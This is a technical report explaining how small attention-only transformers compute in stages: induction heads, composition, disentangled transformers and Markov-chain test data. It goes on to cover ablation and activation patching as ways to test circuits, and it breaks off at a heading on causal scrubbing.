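# How a Three-Layer Attention-Only Transformer Solves a Task in Stages, and What Layer-by-Layer Circuit Analysis Can Establish

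## What an attention-only transformer computes

A transformer is a neural network that makes predictions from a sequence of symbols by passing it through a stack of layers. Language models are transformers too large for anyone to trace every calculation in them, so researchers also train very small ones, with two or three layers, on tasks simple enough to solve on paper. This report examines what each layer of such a network contributes to the answer once the network has learned its task, and how one could tell.

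*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes a three-layer network in which the first layer compares pairs of symbols, the second pools the comparisons, and the third uses the totals to choose a past symbol to copy. Explanations like this are part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover an algorithm from the weights and internal values of a trained network. They are usually about circuits. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model whose nodes are components such as attention heads and neurons, and whose edges are the interactions between them. In practice, researchers use the word only for a subgraph that carries out some identifiable computation.

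### Tokens and the residual stream

The symbols that a transformer processes are its tokens. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one; in the small tasks it is a letter from a short alphabet. A one-hot vector represents a token as a list of zeros with a single 1, so that with the alphabet A, B, C the token B becomes (0, 1, 0). An embedding matrix $E$ then maps the one-hot vector to a vector of $d$ numbers. The network also needs a record of where each token stands, because attention works by weighted averages and an average does not depend on the order of its terms. The simplest position encoding adds a second vector, one for each place in the sequence:

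$$x_i = E\,e_{s_i} + F\,e_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the token at position $i$, $e_{s_i}$ is its one-hot vector, $e_i$ is a one-hot vector for the position, and the matrix $F$ holds the position vectors.

This $x_i$ is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector that the network keeps at each position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, an output matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at each position into one score per symbol, called a logit, and a normalisation turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

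### Where a head looks and what it moves

In an attention-only transformer, each layer consists of one or more attention heads that work in parallel. A head first compares the vector at its own position $i$ with the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. To do so it multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$, which gives a query $q_i$, and multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_K$, which gives a key $k_j$. The dot product of query and key is the raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

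$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

The number $d_h$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The sum stops at $i$ because the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Without the mask, a network in training could attend to the token it should predict. The full table of weights $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention map.

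If a head at the third position has scores of 2, 0 and 1 for the first three positions, their exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the scores were ten times larger, the first position would get more than 0.999 of the weight. Scaling up the scores therefore turns an average into a near-exact choice of one token, and many hand-built networks rely on this.

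The head then uses the weights to move information. A value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$ determine what it takes from each position and in what form it adds this to the stream:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

An attention head's queries and keys, which set the attention weights, can be separated from its values and outputs, which determine what information the head moves. Elhage and colleagues call these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit, using "circuit" in a narrower sense to refer to products of weight matrices within one head. They justify the separation with a thought experiment in which the network runs twice. The first run records every attention map, and the second holds those maps fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens.

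An attention map easily shows where a head gets its information, but the content of that information is harder to inspect. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that the vector a head moves is dense, and that nothing in ordinary training makes its coordinates correspond to anything a person could name. Even a striking attention map is therefore weak evidence about what a head does.

### How layers compute in stages

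A head in the first layer can compare only tokens and positions, because the residual stream contains nothing else yet. It cannot represent three words jointly. Elhage and colleagues found one-layer models that had learned to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". In a single head, the score linking "keep" to "in" is separate from the effect of "keep" on the next word, so a head that raises the probability of both phrases also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

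A second layer changes this, because its heads compare vectors to which the first layer has already added something. Write $M$ for the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ of a second-layer head (leaving out the scaling), and $o_i$ for what a first-layer head wrote at position $i$. The raw score is then

$$(x_i + o_i)^\top M (x_j + o_j) = x_i^\top M x_j + o_i^\top M x_j + x_i^\top M o_j + o_i^\top M o_j$$

The first term is a comparison of tokens that a one-layer network could also make. In the second term, the earlier head's output enters through the query, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition. In the third, it enters through the key (K-composition), and in the last, it enters through both.

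In K-composition, a later head's keys use the output of an earlier head. For example, a first-layer head might copy to each position the token just before it. A second-layer head whose keys use that copy can then find positions by what preceded them. The induction head, a two-layer circuit, depends on this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat whatever followed it. In Q-composition, what an earlier head has gathered at the current position affects where the later head attends. For instance, a running total stored there could influence which past token the later head attends to.

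The earlier head's output can also enter the later head through its values, which is called V-composition. The second head then moves information that the first head has already moved, and together they act as a single "virtual" head whose attention map is the matrix product of the two maps. For example, two heads that each attend one position back form a virtual head that attends two positions back. V-composition only moves information, so it adds less than the other two kinds of composition, in which the first head's output helps determine where the second head attends.

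Heads in the same layer cannot use each other's outputs, so if each step in a chain of dependent steps needs its own head, the chain needs at least as many layers as steps. A three-layer network could therefore make comparisons in the first layer, sum the results in the second and make a choice based on the sum in the third. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network divides the work this way.

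Standard transformers place a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), after each attention layer. The MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and projects the result back into the residual stream. Leaving these blocks out simplifies the analysis. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) states that the residual stream at every layer is then a linear combination of the initial embeddings and the outputs of the earlier heads. If the model also lacks layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most small-model studies drop, an investigator can divide the logit of any symbol exactly into one contribution per head plus one from the token itself. The network is still non-linear because the softmax weights depend on the input, but all of the non-linearity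 is in the attention maps.

Leaving out MLPs makes an attention-only transformer less relevant to real language models. Elhage and colleagues estimated that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they called neglecting MLPs a major weakness of their work. They did so partly because attention raised new problems worth isolating, and partly because they had made much less progress on MLPs.

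### The disentangled transformer

Even without MLPs, the residual stream is hard to interpret. All heads add to the same $d$ numbers, and two heads may use overlapping directions. The coordinates also have no fixed meaning, because the network behaves the same if the stream is rotated and every matrix that acts on it is rotated to match.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed models without the overlap. Each head appends its output to the stream as a new block, so every stored quantity has its own location. Each head also uses one named variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values, and attends to a single position instead of averaging over several. After training, they could convert the network automatically into a Python program. Such a program can be inspected but may still be wrong. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer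 Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) examined one that counts repeated symbols. It made no errors on a sampled test set, but it returned six for an input of seven identical symbols because it had no output label for seven.

Later theoretical work kept the appended blocks and dropped most of the other constraints. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, gave the definition now in general use. The input at each position is the one-hot token followed by the one-hot position, with no learned embedding. A single matrix $\tilde A$ replaces the query and key matrices of each head, and the final output matrix absorbs all the value matrices. A layer with $H_\ell$ heads then produces

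$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \left(h_i^{(\ell-1)},\ \hat h_i^{(\ell,1)},\ \dots,\ \hat h_i^{(\ell,H_\ell)}\right)$$

where each $\hat h_i$ is a weighted average of the complete vectors $h_j^{(\ell-1)}$ at positions up to $i$. Every head copies the whole stream, so the width multiplies: $d_\ell = (1+H_\ell)\,d_{\ell-1}$, starting from the number of symbols plus the number of positions. For two symbols, ten positions and layers of one, three and one heads, the width goes from 12 to 24, then 96, then 192. In Friedman and colleagues' version each head adds only one variable, and the width grows by a fixed amount per head.

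As a result, the weight matrices divide into labelled blocks. Each block of $\tilde A$ links one stored quantity on the query side to one on the key side, and if a block is all zeros, that pair does not affect the head's attention scores. When Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled transformers on sequences of 20 tokens, only one block in each attention matrix and one in the output matrix grew large, so the quantities each layer compared could be read from the weights.

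Nichani and colleagues proved an equivalence between disentangled and ordinary attention-only transformers, which bears on whether findings about one apply to the other. Any attention-only transformer, whatever its width, has a disentangled counterpart with the same depth, number of heads, and output on every input. For each layer, the proof builds a matrix $Z$ from the embeddings and value matrices such that the ordinary residual vector equals $Z$ times the disentangled one, so the ordinary stream is a compressed copy of the disentangled stream. Every disentangled transformer also has an ordinary counterpart, but the proof gives that counterpart a residual stream as wide as the disentangled network's last layer.

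Later papers tend to cite this theorem simply as an equivalence and leave out the width, which can be large. For sequences of 128 tokens, the length D'Angelo and colleagues used, a disentangled network with one, three and one heads in its three layers is more than 2,000 numbers wide, while the standard transformers they trained for comparison had streams of 64 or 128. The theorem does not guarantee that such narrow networks can carry out the same computation. They may well be able to, since a construction typically leaves most of the appended blocks unused, but showing this requires evidence about the narrow networks themselves. The theorem also covers only which functions a network can represent, so gradient descent could still reach different solutions in the two designs.

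Researchers still use the device, however. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) uses it as a proxy for the standard network, and D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, use a variant that encodes the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions.

### Markov chains as test data

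To judge what a small network has learned, it helps to know exactly how its data arose. Many of these studies generate sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A transition matrix $P$ lists those probabilities, with a row for each current symbol and a column for each possible successor:

| Current symbol | Next is A | Next is B |
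|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each row sums to 1. Starting from A, the probability that the next two symbols are A and then B is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Over a long run, the chain spends 80% of its time on A and 20% on B, whichever symbol came first. These shares are its stationary distribution.

Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector on each side picks out a single entry, so $e_A^\top P\, e_B$ is 0.1, the probability of moving from A to B. The score in a disentangled head has the same form, which makes Markov chains well suited to attention. The head's attention matrix can hold a table of transition probabilities, or of their logarithms, and look up the entry for any pair of tokens. The experimenter knows $P$ and therefore also knows the best possible prediction. The usual measure of how far a network's prediction $q$ is from the true distribution $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler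 divergence, $\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

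## 2021 to 2024: two-layer circuits that copy and count

Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer attention-only models use composition mostly to form induction heads, which complete a pattern such as "A B … A" with B.

### Copying in two steps

Given the sequence D A B C A, the network must predict what comes after the second A. In the first layer, a previous-token head uses only the position vectors to attend from each position to the one before it, and adds a copy of the previous token to the residual stream. The first position has no predecessor, so it can only attend to itself.

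| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | D | A | B | C | A |
| Token stored by the first layer | D | D | A | B | C |

In the second layer, the head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the stored tokens, which is an example of K-composition. Only position 3 holds a stored A. If a match scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, position 3 gets $e^5/(e^5+4)$, about 0.97, of the attention. The value path then takes position 3's own token, B, and the output matrix raises the logit for B. Because the score depends only on whether two tokens are equal, the rule also works for pairs of letters that never occurred together in training.

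This circuit is hard to find in a large model by reading its weights, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by behaviour. The team fed models a sequence of random tokens, repeated several times, and looked for heads that attended to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raised the logit of the token they attended to (copying). Random tokens rule out predictions from memorised phrases, but the test does not identify the mechanism. In GPT-2, the same team saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head fetches the *position* of the current token's previous occurrence and a later head uses Q-composition to attend one place further on.

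Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research checked how well the two-step description fits real heads in two-layer attention-only models. Removing a head increases the model's loss, so he replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of that increase this prevented. For the first-layer head, exact attention to the previous token prevented 99% of the increase. For the second-layer head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token prevented about 65%, and adding matches on two consecutive tokens prevented another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of that head's contribution unexplained.

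### Why one layer is not enough

The induction head has to attend to B because A comes before it. In a one-layer network, the attention score between two positions depends only on what those two positions contain, and the position holding B contains no information about the token before it.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this into a theorem with an argument about two people who share a puzzle. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1,\dots,f_k$, and Bob has an index $i^*$. Alice may send Bob one message, after which Bob must name the bit $f_{i^*}$. Since she does not know the index, her message needs at least $k$ bits. Now interleave their information in one sequence:

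$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e_i$ to 0. The final "?" then appears exactly once earlier in the sequence, followed by $f_{i^*}$, so a network that performs induction outputs the bit Bob needs. In a one-layer network, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average in which every token contributes a separate term. Alice can add up the terms for her bits and send Bob only the totals, which takes a number of bits proportional to heads × width × numerical precision. That product must therefore grow at least in proportion to the sequence length. The argument fails for two layers because, after the first layer, the position of each $f_i$ also holds a copy of $e_i$, so Alice can no longer compute her terms alone. A two-layer network can perform induction with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows as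 the logarithm of the sequence length.

A one-layer network can do induction on short sequences if it is large enough, but in practice small ones do poorly. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a task that required copying from the context. Accuracy was around 55% with one layer and more than 95% with two.

Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by changing the architecture. Their "smeared key" mixes each position's key with the key of the position before it, in a proportion that the head learns:

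$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes the learned number $\alpha$ into the range from 0 to 1. With this change, one-layer models acquired the ability they had lacked, and two-layer models acquired it earlier in training. The missing piece in an ordinary one-layer model is therefore a key that contains information about the preceding token.

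### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information in the prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, where a lower loss at the 500th means more in-context learning. Across 34 models, this difference grew abruptly during training. It was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) before about 2.5 billion tokens, reached around 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, when the training loss also had a bump. One-layer models were the exception, with no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

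The changes in individual predictions, including the mistakes, fit this account. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared earlier. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

The team also had causal evidence for small models. They ablated one head at a time, setting its output to zero while holding all attention maps at the values recorded in an intact run. The results are easy to interpret because, in an attention-only model, this amounts to subtracting the head's terms from the logits. Almost all the in-context learning in these models came from induction heads. Removing one of the other heads usually raised the in-context learning score, probably because the model then needed the context to predict tokens it would otherwise have predicted without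 it.

Because this method holds the attention maps fixed at their values from the intact run, the induction head still attends to the right place when the previous-token head is removed. The method therefore attributes the whole effect to the second layer, although the second layer could not find its target without the first. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a complementary test in a two-layer network trained to label items from examples. When the researchers kept the second layer's inputs intact and removed only the direct path from first-layer heads to the output, accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. The direct path had mattered earlier in training, but by the end the first layer contributed almost entirely through its effect on the second layer.

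The evidence for large models was much weaker. Olsson and colleagues studied models of up to 13 billion parameters but did not run ablations on the full-scale ones, because the compute required grows faster than model size. They had only 14 or 15 training snapshots of each large model, against 200 for each small one, so events that happened at different times could seem simultaneous. A common cause could also explain the coincidence. If the bump marks the point at which a network learns to compose layers at all, many circuits might form then, and induction heads might account for only some of the improvement. MLPs add another difficulty, because a head's effect may depend on how a later MLP processes its output. The team found some suggestive cases, such as a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that passed the test for induction and also attended to the matching word in a translation.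 They nonetheless rated their evidence as causal for small attention-only models and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

Later ablations partly filled the gap. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads from pretrained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on a synthetic task to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of random other heads made little difference. That makes induction heads necessary for this one kind of prediction, a narrower claim than the 2022 claim.

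### From copying to counting

When the token after A varies, as in "A B … A C … A", the second-layer head finds two matches with equal scores, so it splits its attention evenly between them and outputs a mixture of B and C. For a Markov chain, this mixture is close to the best possible prediction, because the shares of B and C estimate the transition probabilities from A.

*Birth of a Transformer* used an intermediate task. Its sequences mostly followed one fixed table of letter-pair frequencies taken from Shakespeare, which a network could memorise. A few "trigger" letters were each followed by the same letter throughout a sequence, but that letter changed from sequence to sequence. A network could predict that letter from a single earlier occurrence of the trigger. Bietti and colleagues found that networks learned the fixed letter pairs first and the induction head later. When the triggers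 were the same in all sequences, the head responded only to them, so the network had stored the list of triggers in its attention weights. When the triggers varied, the head responded to every repeated letter.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, removed the fixed table. They drew a new transition matrix for every sequence, with all possible rows equally likely, so that the network could predict well only by estimating the matrix from the sequence in front of it. With $c_{ij}$ for the number of times symbol $j$ has followed symbol $i$, $N_i$ for the number of observed transitions from $i$, and $k$ symbols in the alphabet, the best estimate is

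$$\hat P_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

The added 1 and $k$ keep the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there are few observations.

For example, suppose the network reads A B A B A A B A and has to predict the next letter. The circuit leaves position 1 out of its count because no letter comes before it.

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | B | A | B | A | A | B | A |
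| Stored previous token | A | B | A | B | A | A | B |
| Matches the current A | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Four positions match, and their own tokens are B, B, A and B. Each gets a quarter of the attention, so the head outputs 0.75 for B and 0.25 for A. The formula above gives $(3+1)/(4+2)$, about 0.67, for B. Plain averaging produces somewhat too extreme probabilities on a short sequence, though the difference shrinks as the counts grow.

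Edelman and colleagues constructed a two-layer network by hand that does this counting, then studied how trained networks learn to do it. At first the trained networks predicted every symbol with equal probability. Then they predicted each symbol by its overall frequency in the sequence, which in the example would give B only 3/8. After a rapid drop in the loss, they predicted from transitions, nearly as well as the best possible predictor. Their final attention maps resembled those of the hand-built network. The researchers also found evidence that the middle stage slows learning. When they changed the training data so that overall frequencies were useless, networks reached the final solution sooner, even as measured on the original data.

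### Learning which token to store

In a Markov chain, each token depends only on the one before it. Nichani and colleagues let it depend on any one earlier token instead. They fixed a graph that assigns each position at most one "parent", and generated each token from the transition matrix row for its parent's token. The transition matrix was new for every sequence, but the graph stayed the same, so if position 5 depended on position 3 in one sequence, it did so in all of them.

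The two-layer solution barely changes. The first layer attends from each position to its parent instead of its neighbour, and stores the parent's token. The second layer then averages over all positions whose stored token equals the current one, $s_T$:

$$\hat\pi(s' \mid s_T) = \frac{\#\{i : s_{p(i)} = s_T,\ s_i = s'\}}{\#\{i : s_{p(i)} = s_T\}}$$

where $p(i)$ is the parent of position $i$. In the trained disentangled networks whose few large weight blocks the previous section mentioned, the first-layer block turned out to be a copy of the graph, and the second-layer block an identity matrix, which scores whether two tokens are equal. This is better evidence than similar attention maps, since the weights determine what the network does on every input.

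The team also explained why training finds the graph. At the start, the gradient that pushes position $i$ to attend to position $j$ is governed by

$$g_{ij} = \sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu(s')}\,\Pr[s_j = s,\ s_i = s'] - 1$$

averaged over transition matrices $\pi$, with $\mu$ for the stationary distribution. The quantity is zero if the two tokens are independent. For the parent it equals a standard measure of statistical dependence, the χ² mutual information, and no other position can exceed it, because whatever an earlier token reveals about token $i$ has to pass through the parent. In the two-letter chain from the previous section, with probabilities 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, $g$ is 0.25 for the preceding token and 0.125 for the one two places back. Attention to the preceding token therefore grows faster, and the softmax turns its lead into nearly all of the weight.

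Nichani and colleagues used this to prove that gradient descent recovers the graph and that the loss approaches its minimum as sequences get longer. The trained network also works on transition matrices unlike those in training, as long as none of their entries is too small. The proof covers a simplified procedure that trains the first layer and then the second, and keeps all the blocks that should be zero at zero. In the experiments, they trained the full disentangled network and it reached the same solution, so the simplification seems to have made little difference.

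When each token has several parents, the construction needs one first-layer head per parent, and the second layer compares whole groups of stored tokens. Trained networks divided the parents among their heads in this way, although the proof about training does not cover this case.

### Smoothing the counts

These analyses assumed attention so sharp that it falls only on exact matches. When the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens, exact matches quickly become rare as $k$ grows. With five symbols there are 25 contexts of length two, and a short sequence may not contain an earlier occurrence of the current one. Statisticians who built language models by counting n-grams (runs of $n$ tokens) handled the same problem with smoothing, which blends in evidence from shorter contexts or adds small constants to the counts.

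D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that the induction circuit can do both. In their construction, $k$ first-layer heads store the last $k$ tokens at each position. The second-layer head adds a score $\beta_r$ for every place $r$ at which the stored tokens agree with the current context, and the softmax turns the sum into a weight. Write $M$ for the set of places that agree, $N_M(m)$ for the number of positions with exactly that pattern of agreement and token $m$, $N_M$ for the same count over all tokens, and $|V|$ for the number of symbols. The prediction is then

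$$\frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_M e^{\sum_{r\in M}\beta_r}\,N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_M e^{\sum_{r\in M}\beta_r}\,N_M}$$

The terms with $e^\kappa$ appear only if every sequence begins with a special start token, which the head can attend to in any context.

With $k=1$, the earlier example shows both effects. Without a start token, a match has weight $e^\beta$ and a non-match has weight 1. At $\beta = 0$ the head gives B its share of positions 2 to 8, which is 3/7. For very large $\beta$ it gives 3/4. If $e^\beta = 6$, the three matching Bs weigh 18, the matching A weighs 6 and the three other As weigh 3, so B gets 18/27, or 0.67. This matches the best estimate from the formula of Edelman and colleagues, but a different sequence would need a different $\beta$. With a start token, the head can reproduce the formula exactly for any sequence. If it attends only to matches and the start token,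 and the start token counts as two extra matches split evenly between A and B, the result is $(c+1)/(N+2)$.

Trained networks used whichever method suited the data. The experiments used five symbols and contexts of length two. When contexts were unrelated, networks spread some attention over partial matches if there was no start token, and attended to the start token and exact matches if there was one. In another version of the task, contexts that shared their most recent token tended to have similar continuations. Networks trained on this version used partial matches even with a start token, and gave more weight to matches on the most recent token than on the older one. The construction, with only its two $\beta$ values trained, matched the fully trained networks on this task. A standard transformer with an MLP and layer normalisation developed the same attention patterns.

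Attention that spreads over imperfect matches can therefore be part of the algorithm. Someone who knew only the exact-match account might have dismissed the spread as noise from unfinished training.

### How few numbers describe the circuit

The blocks in these weight matrices are so simple that training may have to find only a few numbers. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a task in which the network sees pairs of items and labels and must give the label of a repeated item. Items and labels were vectors with $D$ entries, and the two-layer disentangled network had $28D^2$ weights. They proved that the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training, however large $D$ is.

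The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors in the same way does not change the distribution of the data, so it cannot change the average gradient either. The rotation also transforms each block of the gradient, and the only blocks that stay the same under every such rotation are multiples of the identity or of a fixed matrix that links the positions of items to those of their labels. This leaves 3 free numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output. The argument assumes that the weights start at zero, the data has no preferred direction, and the gradients are averaged over the whole distribution. Training on random samples also produced the predicted structure.

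Experiments showed that only three of the 19 numbers matter. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the repeated item attend to the label whose stored item matches, and the third copies that label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three, learning followed almost the same course and was slightly faster, so the other 16 do not help the circuit form. They also proved that the three always emerge in the same order, and that the time this takes grows with the square of the context length.

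Simple models of this kind also help explain why the circuit appears so suddenly. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, an earlier study of a similar task, reduced the induction head to two parameters and attributed the jump to three nested steps that the network learns one after another. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, analyzed the case of Markov chains. The two dominant parameters there are how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token and how strongly the second layer matches on what the first has stored. Each does little to reduce the loss without the other, so the loss is nearly flat at the start. Weak statistical regularities in the data slowly increase both parameters, and once they are large enough for the softmax to sharpen, the loss falls steeply.

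### Telling two circuits apart

Gibson and colleagues also measured what each layer did throughout training in two-layer networks with MLPs. They generated the training sequences from a limited set of transition matrices, so the network could either estimate transitions from the context or memorise the matrices and work out which one had produced the sequence. They tracked the first layer's attention to the previous token and the second layer's attention to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. They also measured the effective number of positions over which each layer spread its attention.

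| What the network does | Previous-token attention in layer 1 | Spread in layer 1 | Matching in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts from symbol frequencies in the context | low | wide | low |
| Counts transitions in the context | high | narrow | high |
| Recognises a memorised chain by its transitions | high | narrow | low |

A previous-token head in the first layer therefore does not prove that a network has an induction circuit. In networks that recognised memorised chains, the second layer averaged information about neighbouring pairs over the whole sequence, and the last MLP combined this average with the current token to make the prediction. The researchers confirmed the average's role by taking it from a sequence generated by one matrix and inserting it into a run on a sequence generated by another. The network then predicted according to the first matrix.

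This second circuit resembles the three-layer network at the centre of this report. Both extract information about pairs, pool it over the context and use the result to make the prediction, but the second circuit needs MLPs for the first and last steps. These trained networks used it to recognise stored matrices, although Gibson and colleagues showed with a minimal model that, in some architectures, the same design can also predict sequences from matrices that were not in its training data.

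In every sequence these researchers used, the relevant tokens were in predictable positions, and both circuits depend on this. Depending on the task, the relevant tokens were the preceding token, the last $k$ tokens, or the parent in a fixed graph. A first-layer head could therefore learn during training where to look, and attend there by position alone. If the next token depended on the preceding one in some sequences and on the token three places back in others, a head fixed on the preceding token would store the wrong one in the second kind of sequence, and the second layer would count transitions that are of little use for predicting the next token. The network would first have to infer from each sequence how far back to look.

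## From 2022: testing a circuit by intervention

A network that infers how far back to look needs a longer circuit than an induction head, and longer circuits are easier to misread. Attention maps alone are weak evidence for such a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers argued in 2019 over whether attention explains a model's output at all. A more direct test is to change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as it should if the proposed circuit is correct.

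### What an attention map leaves out

If the vector $W_O W_V x_j$ that a head takes from position $j$ is close to zero, the head can put all its attention on that position and add almost nothing to the residual stream. Even a large output has no effect if no later layer uses its direction.

Two heads can also attend to the same token with opposite effects. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". Three heads attended to "Mary" and raised its logit. Two others also copied from the names they attended to, but with the sign reversed, so they lowered the logit of "Mary".

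Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, separately tested the effects of where attention heads attend and what they write. They changed how often two symbols occurred in a prompt, which changed the preferred answer of the language model Pythia-410M. They then replaced either the attention weights or the values of important heads with those from a run with the other count. In three of four symbol orderings, the values alone reproduced most of the effect, scoring 0.85 to 0.92 out of 1, while the attention weights alone scored 0.12 to 0.35. Comparing attention maps in these three orderings would have missed most of what changed. In the fourth ordering, both mattered.

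### Ablation

Ablation replaces the output of a part with something uninformative. In the earlier example, D A B C A, the induction circuit predicts B because position 3 holds a stored A. If this account is right, ablating either of the circuit's two heads should destroy the prediction. How the prediction fails depends on the replacement, as the first-layer head shows when a match scores 5 and a non-match 0:

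| Replacement for the stored tokens | Attention from position 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 0.97 on position 3 | almost all B |
| Zeros | 0.2 on every position | 0.4 A; 0.2 each for B, C and D |
| Mean over many sequences | 0.2 on every position | the same mixture |
| Resampled from B C A D B | 0.97 on position 4 | almost all C |

The mean contains a quarter of each letter, so every position scores 5/4 and attention is again uniform. Resampling replaces the head's output with its output on another sequence. In this example, the stored tokens become B, B, C, A, D, and the network copies the wrong letter with high confidence.

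Setting a part's output to zero is arbitrary, because later parts of the network may rely on its average output. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they instead used each part's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name was right but kept the information that a name should come next. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, argues for resampling. Researchers who call a part unimportant usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the particular input. Resampling keeps the part's normal range of outputs and breaks only their link to the correct answer.

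An experimenter can also ablate one connection, or edge, instead of a whole head. If the induction account is right, cutting the edge from the previous-token head to the second layer's keys should ruin the model's prediction, while cutting the head's edges to the queries, the values or the final output should have little effect. Ablating the whole head removes all these edges at once, so it cannot show which one matters.

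A part of a network can be active even if ablating it barely lowers performance. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copied the right name, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspected that the network had learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

### Activation patching

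In activation patching, the replacement comes from a second input that differs from the first in a chosen way. Changing the second letter of D A B C A gives D C B C A. The final A now has no earlier occurrence, so all scores are 0 and B gets a fifth of the attention. According to the induction account, this change in attention depends on one stored value. If an experimenter copies the first-layer head's output at position 3 from the original run into the altered one, the second-layer head should match the A stored there and give B 0.97 of its attention. Copying the token A back to position 2 after the first layer has run should not help B, because the information used in the keys has already moved to position 3.

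The experiment can also be run in reverse. Moving the altered value into the original run should reduce B's share to 0.2. The first direction tests whether the value can restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

Restoring the behaviour does not show that the patched parts could produce it alone, because the rest of the network is still running. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that patched-in information can also reach the output through edges outside the proposed circuit. A stricter test runs the original input and ablates every edge outside the circuit, so information about the input can flow only through the circuit.

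### Causal scrubbing

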